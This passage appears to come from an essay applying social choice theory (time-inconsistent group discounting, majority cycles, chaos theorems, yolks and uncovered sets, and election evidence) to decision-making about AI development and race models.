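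Averaging probabilities also gives different results depending on whether the group averages before or after it learns new evidence. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if AI is coming soon. If the group first averages 90% and 10% and then updates on the result, its probability rises from 50% to 80%. If the factions update first, they move to about 97% and 31%, which average 64%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) showed that a group can avoid this by averaging its members' values in the ordinary way but their beliefs geometrically, which means multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. In the example, that gives 80% in either order. Under some mild conditions, no other kind of rule makes a group both choose and learn as a rational individual would. A group that uses this rule would still reject the crash programme that all its members support.

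People can agree for opposite reasons even when they share the same uncertainty. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), two politicians both put the chance of an event at between 20% and 80%. A reform would be worth 30 to Ann if the event happens and −70 if it does not, and the reverse to Bob. Neither judges the status quo, worth 0 to both, to be at least as good as the reform, because the reform's expected value is positive for Ann if the chance is 80% and for Bob if it is 20%. Yet the average of the reform's value to the two of them is −20 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura proved that a group which always respects this kind of shared hesitation must ignore the values of all but one member, unless it listens only to people with identical, precise probabilities.

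### Why a group may not keep its promises to wait

People who agree about every risk can still disagree about how much to discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 now. Someone who applies the same factor to every year never changes her plans merely because time has passed, but a group whose members use different factors can.

Suppose an AI company will finish a powerful model in some future year. It can release the model at once for a gain of 10, or test it for a year and gain 14. The company has two equally weighted factions. The impatient faction has a discount factor of 0.5 and always wants to release at once, because it values 14 a year later at only 7. The patient faction has a discount factor of 0.9 and always wants to test, because it values the 14 at 12.6. If the company averages their valuations, its choice depends on how far away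 the decision is.

| When the model will be ready | Value of releasing at once | Value of testing for a year | Company's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 9.8 | Release |
| In one year | 7 | 7.42 | Test |
| In five years | 3.11 | 3.83 | Test |

Today, the impatient faction values a unit of gain five years from now at 0.03, while the patient faction values it at 0.59, so the patient faction's wishes dominate the plan. When the model is ready, both factions value those gains fully, and the company releases it without testing it. The company could therefore sincerely promise today to test its model in five years and then break the promise, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their values.

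In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved that this problem extends beyond averaging. They considered groups whose members all experience the same stream of benefits over time and each have a constant discount factor. They required the group's utility function to be smooth, respect unanimity, and be time consistent, which they define as ranking two streams the same way however far in the future they start. If the members' discount factors all differ, the only functions that meet these conditions copy one member's preferences. Like Mongin's result, the theorem applies to a single group with given preferences.

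Their proof starts from the fact that a time-consistent group must have one constant discount factor. If that factor lies between those of its members, there is always some plan that every member likes and the group does not. In the company, a compromise factor would be 0.7. Consider a plan that brings a gain of 20 now, a loss of 60 next year and a gain of 43 the year after:

- The impatient faction values it at 20 − 30 + 10.75 = 0.75.
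- The patient faction values it at 20 − 54 + 34.83 = 0.83.
- A player with a factor of 0.7 values it at 20 − 42 + 21.07 = −0.93.

The impatient faction likes the early gain and the patient faction likes the late one, but the compromise player cares too much about next year's loss for either gain to make up for it.

Voting doesn't help, because the person with the middle discount factor doesn't always decide a majority vote. Jackson and Yariv give an example in which majorities cycle. Three people have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the first cares only about the present and the third weighs all years equally. They compare the status quo with plan A, which brings changes of +1, −6 and +6 over three years, and plan B, which brings +2, −6 and +3.

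| Discount factor | Value of status quo | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

All three people want the same benefits and differ only in patience, yet majorities prefer A to the status quo, B to A, and the status quo to B. Jackson and Yariv found that such cycles always exist when people's tastes are otherwise identical, no majority shares a discount factor, and the group can choose among all possible streams of benefits over time. Cycles may not arise if the group chooses from a short list of options.

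In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv tested how people choose for others who differ in patience. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. The subjects' own pay depended on other subjects' choices. The experimenters assigned discount factors to the group's members and calculated what each payment was worth to each member. In one choice, two members with factors of 0.2 and 0.9 could get 105 each immediately, or a later reward worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. Another choice delayed both options by one period, so the earlier reward was worth 21 to the first and 95 to the second, and the later one 6 and 130. The third member got 80 in every case.

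More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier reward in the first of these choices but the later reward when both rewards were further away. Across several such pairs of choices, 75% of subjects showed this bias towards the present, and only one of the 60 was consistent. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the total payment, while the others also disliked inequality.

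The experiment is weaker evidence about groups than it may seem from these numbers, because each subject decided alone, without negotiating or voting. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, also object that no subject made a plan and later had the chance to abandon it. The subjects treated near and distant choices differently, but this does not show that they would have abandoned a plan.

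Millner and Heal similarly object that Jackson and Yariv's theorem relies on the assumption that a group judges the future in the same way at every date, so it can't change the weight it gives to each member. A group can keep its plans if each member's weight shrinks over time at that member's own discount rate. In the company, equal weights would become about 5% for the impatient faction and 95% for the patient one after five years. The company would then value testing at 12.3, against 10 for immediate release, so it would keep its promise.

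Whether a real group would accept such a shift depends on who belongs to it. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance equally at age 60. By 70, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who still gave them equal weight would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would find unfair. Shifting weights prevent this, and Millner and Heal argue that such weights fit data on household spending fairly well. But they think fixed weights better describe a country deciding how fast to extract its oil, because each generation weighs the opinions of whoever is alive at the time.

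In AI policy, governments resemble the oil country more than the twins. A new Congress has no reason to give impatient members less weight because an earlier Congress listened to them. A company whose founders stay for decades could in principle stick to a bargain like the twins', but its impatient faction would have to accept losing almost all its influence just when the company makes its release decision.

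A rival should therefore be wary of a promise to slow down later, even if it believes the promise is sincere. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups which take more than one member's preferences into account need a way to commit themselves, or they will reverse their decisions. For AI, a treaty with penalties or a law that is hard to repeal might provide that commitment. A year before its model is ready, the company in the example values testing at 7.42 and release at 7, so it would still vote to bind itself. It would no longer do so once the model was finished.

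## The view that majority choice can wander almost anywhere

The groups in the earlier examples mostly chose from short lists, such as accelerate, license or pause. But much of AI policy is a matter of degree, such as how fast a government pushes development and how tightly it restricts chip exports, and these choices can be combined in endless ways. Having so many options makes cycles much harder to avoid. The chaos theorems show that with two or more issues, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to almost any other. The theorems apply to many kinds of group, because some form of majority rule settles most votes in parliaments, businesses and other organisations, as Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017) point out in *The uncovered set and its applications*.

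### Policies as points on a map

A policy space is a map of possible policies on which each dimension is one issue and each person has a favourite point. Suppose three officials decide a country's AI policy by majority vote. The horizontal axis shows the pace of AI development, and the vertical axis shows how tight chip export controls are. The units are arbitrary, and a reference policy is at (0, 0), so negative numbers mean slower development or looser controls than in that policy.

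- Official A's favourite is the reference policy, (0, 0).
- Official B's favourite is (6, 0), which means much faster development and the same export controls.
- Official C's favourite is (3, 5), which means somewhat faster development and much tighter controls.

The simplest assumption is that each official prefers whichever policy is closer to their favourite point, measured by straight-line distance. Each official then has a complete and transitive ranking, because distances are numbers. But the assumption is restrictive, because it means that a unit of pace matters exactly as much as a unit of tightness, and that the controls an official wants don't depend on the pace of development. A real official might want tighter controls when development is faster.

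If the officials voted only on pace, they would have single-peaked preferences, and C's favourite pace of 3 would win. A and C would vote against anything faster, and B and C against anything slower. If they voted only on export controls, 0 would win, because A and B both want it. Together these results give (3, 0), but A and C both prefer (2, 1), A because development is slower and C because controls are tighter. That point is 2.2 units from A's favourite instead of 3, and 4.1 units from C's instead of 5.

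### When one policy beats all the others

In 1967, the economist Charles Plott worked out the special conditions under which a Condorcet winner exists on such a map. They are simplest when an odd number of people have different favourite points and each person prefers policies closer to their own. The winning policy must then be one person's favourite, and everyone else must form pairs whose favourites lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Any move away from that policy helps at most one member of each pair and hurts the person whose favourite it is, so a majority opposes it.

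Suppose five people have favourites at (3, 2), (0, 2), (5, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 6). The second and third lie on opposite sides of (3, 2), and so do the last two, so (3, 2) beats every other policy. If the favourite at (5, 2) moves slightly, to (5, 2.1), the policy (2.999, 2.06) is closer than (3, 2) to that favourite and to those at (0, 2) and (3, 6). So (2.999, 2.06) beats (3, 2) by three votes to two, and the group no longer has a Condorcet winner.

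Median lines give another way to state the condition. A median line has no more than half of the favourite points on either side. Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, explain that a policy can win only if every median line passes through it. If a policy lies to one side of a median line, a small move straight towards the line pleases everyone whose favourite is on the line or beyond it, and those people are a majority. Real people's favourites are almost never arranged so that all the median lines meet at one point, so with two or more issues there is almost never a Condorcet winner.

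### Three votes to a policy that nobody wants

The three officials do not meet Plott's condition. Suppose their country's policy starts at (3, 1.5), roughly in the middle of their favourites, and they vote on three proposals in turn. Each official votes for whichever policy is closer to their favourite.

| Policy | Distance from A's favourite | Distance from B's favourite | Distance from C's favourite | Who prefers it to the policy before |
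|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.5) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.50 | |
| (0.1, 3.2) | 3.20 | 6.71 | 3.41 | A and C |
| (5.9, 6.5) | 8.78 | 6.50 | 3.26 | B and C |
| (5.9, −6.3) | 8.63 | 6.30 | 11.67 | A and B |

Each vote helps two officials a little and hurts the third a lot. No winner gets more than 0.22 units closer to their favourite policy, while the losers end up 3.4, 5.6 and 8.4 units further from theirs. In the last vote, for example, A and B, who both want export controls at 0, choose −6.3 over 6.5 because it is slightly closer to 0, although it makes chip exports much freer than any of the three would like.

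All three now prefer the original policy to the current one, so a fourth vote would restore it unanimously. The same three proposals could then start the cycle again.

### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

The three officials are not an unusual case. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976) assumed that people have distance-based preferences over two or more issues and that no policy is a Condorcet winner. He proved that a series of majority votes can then lead from any policy on the map to any other. The final policy can be arbitrarily extreme, and it can be worse for everybody than the starting one.

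*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this result to preferences that aren't based on straight-line distance. It assumes only that each person's preferences change continuously across the map and that no two people have the same preferences around any point. Virtually all policies then belong to a single cycle, unless some extremely restrictive conditions hold. The result also covers rules other than one person, one vote, provided that one side can always decide when the group splits in two. It could therefore apply to a company whose shareholders have unequal numbers of votes, as long as they can't tie.

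McKelvey's paths can involve large jumps, like the officials' last move from very tight export controls to very loose ones. In 1978, Norman Schofield extended the result to gradual change. He showed that when preferences are smooth and majorities can form cycles among policies very close to one another, a chain of small changes can connect the policies in that area. So a rule against sudden changes may not stop majority choice from wandering.

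Arrow's theorem left open whether majority voting might work for a particular country's actual preferences. The chaos theorems imply that it almost certainly won't if the country's policy involves two or more issues and any combination of policies is possible. In a 1982 book quoted by Econlib, Riker drew the strong conclusion that once majority preferences stop being transitive, they break down completely. Whether people's views on AI policy differ along several dimensions is an empirical question.

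### Why policy might not wander far

McKelvey's first theorem was a response to Gordon Tullock. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, Tullock had argued in 1967 that cycles would generally stay within a small part of the map, but he relied on illustrations rather than a general proof. McKelvey proved that cycles need not stay there. In 1981, Tullock replied by asking why there is so much stability if majorities can go anywhere. Legislatures do not usually swing from one extreme to another and back.

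Part of the answer is that wandering far can take a great many votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measured how many using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The yolk's centre is a kind of middle of the group, and its radius shows how far the group is from meeting Plott's condition. If the condition holds, all the median lines meet at one point and the radius is zero. For three people, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their favourites. The three officials' yolk is centred at about (3, 1.7) and has a radius of about 1.7.

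The yolk helps to explain why McKelvey's theorem is true. If there is no Condorcet winner, at least three median lines just touch the edge of the yolk. Wherever the current policy is, it lies on the same side of at least one of these lines as the yolk's centre. A majority prefers moving to any point between the current policy and its mirror image in that line. The mirror image is further from the centre, so a vote can move policy outwards. Repeated votes can take policy any distance from the centre.

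Policy can return from there in one vote, because a majority always prefers one policy to another that is more than two yolk radii further from the centre. So to get from any policy to any other, it is enough to move far enough out and then propose the destination.

The same margin of two radii limits how fast policy can move outwards. If the yolk has radius r and policy starts at distance d from its centre, then after k votes policy can be at most d + 2kr from the centre. The three officials' policy started about 0.2 units from the centre, so three votes could have moved it at most 10.4 units away, and they moved it 8.5 units away. Moving it 100 units away would take at least 30 votes.

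The five people in the earlier example would move much more slowly. After one person's favourite shifts by 0.1, the radius of their yolk is at most 0.06, so each vote can take them at most 0.12 units outwards. They would need at least 71 votes to get 8.5 units from (3, 2). McKelvey's theorem applies equally to a group that can go far in three votes and one that would need dozens. Feld and colleagues conclude that control over the proposals gives a person less power as the yolk shrinks.

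Moving inwards is much easier, because the officials can get from any policy to any other that is closer to the yolk's centre in at most two votes. If the current policy were (5.9, −6.3), every policy inside the triangle formed by the officials' favourites would beat it in one vote.

Limits on the size of each change slow outward movement even more. Policy has to swing back and forth across the map to keep moving outwards quickly, so the officials' three moves cover 3.4, 6.7 and 12.8 units. Feld and colleagues calculated the effect of banning proposals that change policy by more than 6 units, when the yolk has a radius of 1. One vote can still move policy 2 units further from the centre when it starts 2 units out, but at most about 0.6 from 10 units out and only 0.2 from 30. With two issues, such a limit may eventually stop outward movement altogether, but it probably doesn't with three or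 more.

Voters can also look ahead. Suppose the officials know all three proposals and their order in advance. C likes (5.9, 6.5) slightly better than (0.1, 3.2), but sees that (5.9, 6.5) would lose the next vote to (5.9, −6.3), which C hates. So C votes with A to keep (0.1, 3.2). They do the same against the last proposal, so policy moves only once. When everyone votes like this on a list fixed in advance, the result can be at most four yolk radii further from the centre than the starting policy, however long the list is. For the officials, that limit is about 7 units, so they could not end up at (5.9, −6.3).

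McKelvey's theorem assumes that people will vote for any improvement, however small, but even people without foresight may not bother to vote for tiny ones. If each official required a gain of at least a quarter of a unit to support a change, none of the three proposals would pass. Finding the right proposals deliberately also requires detailed knowledge of everyone's preferences.

Tullock (2000) offered another explanation in *Why no cycles*. Most acts of Congress come out of private negotiations, and he argued that these produce bills no ordinary alternative could beat. Negotiation probably removes many bad proposals before a vote. But if there is no Condorcet winner, every bill would lose to some alternative, so the argument holds only if nobody proposes that alternative or if people stick to the deal when somebody does.

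### How large the yolk is likely to be

A larger group usually has a smaller yolk. If three people's favourites are evenly spaced around a circle, the yolk's radius is half the circle's. With nine people it is about 17%, and with 101 people it is less than 2%. Grofman and Feld show that, in the nine-person case, no policy beats all the others, yet moving even a modest distance from the centre takes several votes.

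Having more voters does not limit the wandering if they form tight blocs. Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987), in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that many voters in three groups near the corners of an equilateral triangle behave much like three voters. A legislature of 300 members could therefore wander as freely as the three officials if it consisted of three equal blocs whose members always agreed. For AI policy, large numbers are less reassuring if parties, agencies or industries hold firmly to separate positions, and more reassuring if opinions are spread fairly evenly around a common centre.

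When the yolk is small, a country with majority rule behaves almost as if it had coherent preferences. A modeller could treat it as one person whose favourite policy is the yolk's centre. The majority agrees with this person whenever one policy is more than two yolk radii closer to the centre than another, and majority preferences between such pairs can't form a cycle. Grofman and Feld call this a "fuzzy ordering".

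The approximation works well for the five people, whose margin is only 0.12 units. It is nearly useless for the three officials, because their margin of 3.4 units is more than half the distance between A's favourite and B's. An approximate order also doesn't show how strongly the group prefers one option to another, which most models of the AI race need.

### Policies that a majority could reasonably reject

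Another way to narrow the possibilities is to ignore any policy that another policy covers. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and also beats everything B beats. For example, if acceleration beats only a pause, while licensing beats both acceleration and a pause, licensing covers acceleration. A candidate or negotiator who wants to win would have no reason to propose acceleration, because licensing would do at least as well against every rival.

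The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers, meaning those that beat every other policy either directly or through one intermediate policy. Researchers define the set in slightly different ways, and Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, found three main versions. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only uncovered policy.

In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986), McKelvey argued that the uncovered set makes majority rule more predictable than his earlier theorems suggest. He showed that it contains the results of three quite different processes:

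- two candidates competing for the votes of a large electorate;
- members of a small committee cooperating with one another;
- legislators voting with the final result in mind, when the agenda comes from the legislators themselves.

McKelvey found that, with distance-based preferences, the uncovered set always lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. Feld and colleagues later reduced this bound to 3.7 radii by computer calculation. So when the yolk is small, all three processes lead to similar policies near the centre, even though a series of majority votes could in principle lead almost anywhere.

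The uncovered set is less informative for the three officials. It excludes every policy outside the triangle of their favourites, because for each of these there is a policy inside the triangle that all three prefer. This rules out the three policies they voted for after leaving (3, 1.5). But almost the whole triangle is uncovered. For three people, a corner of the triangle is uncovered if its angle is at least 60 degrees. C's angle is 62 degrees, while A's and B's are 59 degrees, so only tiny areas at A's and B's corners are excluded. A rival could therefore expect the officials to avoid policies outside the triangle, but could not tell whether they would keep development near its current pace or speed it up a great deal.

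### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments can test these ideas because researchers decide what each person wants. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-person committees choose a point on a two-dimensional map. Each member's pay depended on the point chosen, and different members earned more at different points. Some committees had a Condorcet winner and some did not. The experiments also compared high payments with much lower ones.

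They tested predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The most accurate prediction was that committees would choose the Condorcet winner if there was one. When there wasn't, the committees' choices were still more predictable than some theories had suggested. The size of the payments considerably affected the results, so experiments in which people have little to gain may be a poor guide to politics.

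Later experiments suggest that majority choice is not simply stable when a Condorcet winner exists and chaotic when none does. McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook, in *Experiments on the Core* (1981), found that committees' choices did not depend only on whether there was a Condorcet winner. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann used two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee make several decisions. Committees that had a Condorcet winner moved away from it as the experiment went on. As in earlier research, committees without one were not much less stable.

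The uncovered set may explain why committees without a Condorcet winner are not chaotic. In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (2006), Bianco, Lynch and colleagues re-examined the classic experiments. They then ran new ones for *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008). They developed a technique for estimating uncovered sets and tested it with groups of five people voting by computer and groups of 35 voting on paper. The outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set.

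This would be weak evidence on its own where the uncovered set is large, since almost any sensible compromise would fall inside it. A better test is whether groups' choices follow the uncovered set when people's preferences change, and Bianco and colleagues found that they did. They concluded that majorities still produced instability, but within limits.

It is hard to say how far this applies to countries, because the experimenters gave people fixed preferences over a simple map, while officials can change their minds, discover new issues or disagree about what a policy will do. People may also choose central policies because they seem fair, rather than by thinking about which policies would beat others. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that policy will usually stay near the middle than they are for any single explanation of why.

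### What a majority would support and what it will do

The theorems cover which changes a majority would prefer, but don't cover whether anyone will propose them. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) warned against treating a feature of a model as a feature of the world. A model may have no stable policy because it leaves out whatever keeps policy stable in the world. Losers may also disrupt a policy that looks stable in a model, for example by raising a new issue or moving the decision elsewhere.

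Policy can also be predictable without being stable. Fiorina and Shepsle imagine a committee whose decisions seem to move around the map without any pattern. An observer might then discover that the members took turns as chair and that each decision was the current chair's favourite policy. Anyone who knew the order of the chairs could predict the committee's decisions, even though the majority had no consistent ranking.

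So a modeller who finds that majorities cycle over AI race policy cannot infer that the policy will change. On the officials' path, A and C would support a move from (3, 1.5) to (0.1, 3.2). To predict that the country will make that move, the modeller also needs to know who can propose it, what the others expect to happen next, and whether A and C would bother to vote for such a small gain.

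## The view that cycles are rare

The chaos theorems allow people to have almost any preferences, and a common reply is that real disagreements are more orderly. Most people who argue about AI may place the options on the same line from caution to speed and differ only in which point they prefer. If so, majority preferences cannot cycle, and a country or company can have the coherent ranking of outcomes that race models assume.

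### One line and the person in the middle

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why majority preferences don't cycle when voters have single-peaked preferences along a shared line. Suppose five officials vote on how fast their country should build advanced AI, on a scale from 0 for a complete pause to 10 for a crash programme. Their favourite speeds are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each official likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

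The middle favourite is 4, with two officials on each side. It beats any faster speed because a faster speed is further from what the officials at 1, 3 and 4 want. It beats any slower speed because a slower speed is further from what the officials at 4, 8 and 10 want. So 4 is the Condorcet winner. The same argument works for any odd number of people, and the result is called the median voter theorem.

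The theorem holds even if people do not always prefer the option closer to their favourite. The official at 4 may like 5 less than 1, for example, if she fears haste more than delay. The group would also still choose 4 if the official at 8 came to prefer 10, or if the official at 1 came to prefer 3. By contrast, the five people on the two-issue map lost their Condorcet winner when one person's favourite moved by 0.1.

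But a shared line does not give a group everything a race model needs. Suppose three officials choose between slow, moderate and fast development, and value them as follows.

| Official | Slow | Moderate | Fast | Coin toss between slow and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Moderate development beats both slow and fast development by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the first and third officials, also a majority, would rather toss a coin between slow and fast than accept moderate development. Nobody who maximises expected utility could prefer moderate development to each of the other two and also prefer the coin toss, so no payoffs can represent the majority's attitude to risk.

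### What a cycle requires

A majority cycle among three options requires at least one voter with each of three particular rankings. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and nobody is indifferent. Any two majorities share at least one member, so somebody prefers both A to B and B to C, and must rank the options A, B, C. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks them B, C, A and somebody ranks them C, A, B. Each option therefore comes first for one of these people, second for another and last for the third.

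Amartya Sen's 1966 condition of value restriction rules out majority cycles. It requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet the condition because nobody ranks the option in the middle of the line last. But the preferences of bitterly divided people can meet it too. If everyone thinks a pause is either the best AI policy or the worst, nobody ranks it second, so majorities cannot cycle over accelerating, licensing and pausing.

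The hypothetical country with three factions fails the condition, because each goal is one faction's first choice, another's second and another's last. Its preferences are also not single-peaked on any line, because whichever goal is in the middle is some faction's last choice.

| Order of the goals | What the line might measure | Faction that breaks single-peakedness |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, lead alone, both restrain | Worldwide pace of AI development | Chip exporters, who rank leading alone last |
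| Both race, both restrain, lead alone | Chip sales | Security hawks, who rank mutual restraint last |
| Lead alone, both race, both restrain | Effort to get ahead of the rival | Safety advocates, who rank a race last |

Each faction ranks the goals by a single standard. The safety advocates care about pace, the exporters about sales and the hawks about getting ahead. The country's preferences form a cycle because the factions use different standards, even though each standard is simple.

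### How often chance alone would produce a cycle

A large group usually includes at least one person with each possible ranking, so conditions like Sen's almost never hold exactly. Researchers have therefore calculated how often cycles would occur if people chose their rankings at random, with every ranking equally likely, a model called impartial culture. With three people and three options, each person has six possible rankings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Twelve of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 5.6%.

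The chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises with more people and much faster with more options. Figures in Harrison-Trainor (2020), *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, imply that for very large groups the chance is 8.8% with three options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, proved two general results for odd numbers of voters. Adding two voters always raises the chance if there are at least three options, and adding an option always raises it if there are at least three voters.

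Under this model, a few people choosing from a very long list of options will hardly ever have a Condorcet winner. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Lisa Sauermann, 2022) gives the probability for three people as about 2.78 divided by the square root of the number of options, which is about 3% for 10,000 options.

For large groups, however, the impartial culture assumption usually overstates the risk of cycles. Under this assumption, every ranking is equally likely, so the population is exactly tied on every pair of options and the luck of sampling decides each majority. Even a slight shared leaning changes this. If 51% of a population prefers licensing to acceleration, a random sample of a million people will almost certainly have the same majority, because the lead is about 20 times the typical sampling error.

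Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that, for three options and very large samples, impartial culture makes cycles most likely, as long as the population's own majorities do not already form a cycle. Majority preferences can also be orderly because people share a view, even if imperfectly. In one popular model, a person is less likely to hold a ranking the more it departs from a shared one. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that, as the electorate grows, the top option in the shared ranking becomes the Condorcet winner with near certainty.

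List and Goodin (2001) showed in *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism* that with three options, slight but systematic departures from impartial culture send the chance of a cycle towards either zero or one as the group grows. Zero is the more typical result. But if a country picks officials at random from a population in which the three factions are equally large, the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of officials grows.

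| Number of officials | Chance of a cycle if all six rankings are equally likely | Chance of a cycle if the officials come from the three factions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 22% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 37% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 57% |
| Very many | 8.8% | Nearly 100% |

Sauermann proved that no other pattern of opinion produces cycles more often when people's rankings are independent. So theory alone is not enough to show whether cycles are rare. That depends on whether real opinions are closer to variations on a shared ranking or to the three factions.

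### Majority cycles in real elections

Cycles are extremely rare among voters choosing between parties. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in 253 national elections held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. After each election, people in a representative survey sample rated how much they liked up to nine parties or candidates, on an eleven-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings of 424,413 people into rankings and worked out the winner of each two-way vote.

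They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle instead, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented voters. Cycles were also rare lower down the rankings. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle, whereas around 700 would have if all rankings had been equally likely.

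A survey can miss a cycle by chance, so Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents to each survey. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of these samples contained a cycle. They also added random noise to the ratings and tried another way to fill in missing answers, and got similar results.

Cycles are probably rare because voters mostly judge parties by their distance on a left–right scale. Voters therefore seldom rank a centrist party last, even though few electorates are perfectly single-peaked. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading parties. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat the Greens by only 8. A cycle could have arisen if both of these results had flipped, or if both had stood and D66 had lost its narrow majority over the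 Greens. Barbaro and Kurella explain that the first was very unlikely because only about 5% of respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the only ranking that favours both reversals. Close majorities therefore do not by themselves make a cycle likely.

These electorates had Condorcet winners even though their voters disagreed about more than one thing. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to account for the ratings in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. With two or three dimensions, there is almost never a Condorcet winner among all possible policies, but there can easily be one among a handful of parties.

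The Borda count, which uses each person's whole ranking, chose the Condorcet winner, the one that wins every two-way vote, in 93.4% of cases. This weakens the sceptics' argument that a nation's preferences depend on an arbitrary choice of rule, at least for its favourite party. But a country's government may not share that favourite. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner's party led the government after only 66% of elections.

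Older research, much of it on smaller groups, found more cycles. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2011), in *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence*, summarised 37 studies. Of the 159 elections in these studies, 25 had no option that strictly beat all the others. Gehrlein and Lepelley think such counts overstate how common cycles are, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if they find a cycle in it.

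A group may also have a Condorcet winner but lack coherent preferences. Gehrlein and Lepelley describe a study by Nicolaus Tideman of 87 elections, most of them run by Britain's Electoral Reform Society, with between 3 and 29 candidates. Majority preferences were transitive in 61 of them. In the other 26, the cycles tended to involve narrow majorities and candidates near the middle of the ranking. Such a group has a clear best and worst option but no consistent order for some of the options in between. That would still matter in a model of the AI race, because how much risk a country should take to get its best outcome depends on how it values the other outcomes.

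### Riker, Mackie and the Wilmot Proviso

Surveys of voters do not show whether cycles have mattered in legislatures, whose members can change the options by proposing amendments. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that cycles had shaped American history. He thought politicians usually created them on purpose, by adding amendments, raising new issues or voting against their real preferences. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and rejected them as evidence of cycles.

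One of Riker's cases was the Wilmot Proviso. In 1846, during the war with Mexico, President Polk asked Congress for money to negotiate a peace. David Wilmot, a congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed to ban slavery in any land the United States gained. The House then had three options: money without the ban, money with the ban, or no money. A majority voted to add the ban, and a majority then passed the amended bill. The Senate adjourned without voting on it.

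If members voted according to their real preferences, money with the ban was the Condorcet winner, because it beat both of the other options. Riker estimated how different groups in the House ranked the three options and concluded that majorities were cyclic. No option in a cycle of three beats both of the others, so his conclusion requires at least one of the two votes to have gone against the majority's real preference. This could have happened if some opponents of the war wanted to grant no money but voted for the amended bill to take a public stand against slavery. Roll calls cannot show whether there was a cycle, because each one records a choice between two options rather than a ranking of all three. The case for a cycle therefore depends on Riker's guesses about what members privately wanted.

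Other researchers have reported cycles in legislatures. Harrison-Trainor lists examples from the Swedish parliament, the Norwegian national assembly and a 1953 House of Representatives vote on farm spending. Not every cycle seems to result from deliberate manipulation. Gehrlein and Lepelley mention that Browne and Hamm studied a vote among 621 people and found a cycle but no sign that anyone had misrepresented their preferences.

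Mackie also dismissed the chaos theorems, arguing that experiments had falsified their predictions. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, objects that this confuses two meanings of "cycle". A cycle can be a pattern in people's preferences or a series of decisions in which a group moves from A to B to C and back to A. The theorems are only about preferences. The experimenters deliberately gave committee members preferences without a Condorcet winner to see what the committees would do, so the majority preferences were still cyclic when the committees settled on a policy.

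Ingham's criticism leaves Mackie's objections to the historical cases untouched. If those are right, Riker has few good examples, but the theorems still hold.

### Whether discussion makes people more orderly

Some theorists think discussion can prevent cycles even if people still disagree afterwards. If the hawks, safety advocates and exporters talked long enough, they might still want different things but come to see AI policy as a single question about pace.

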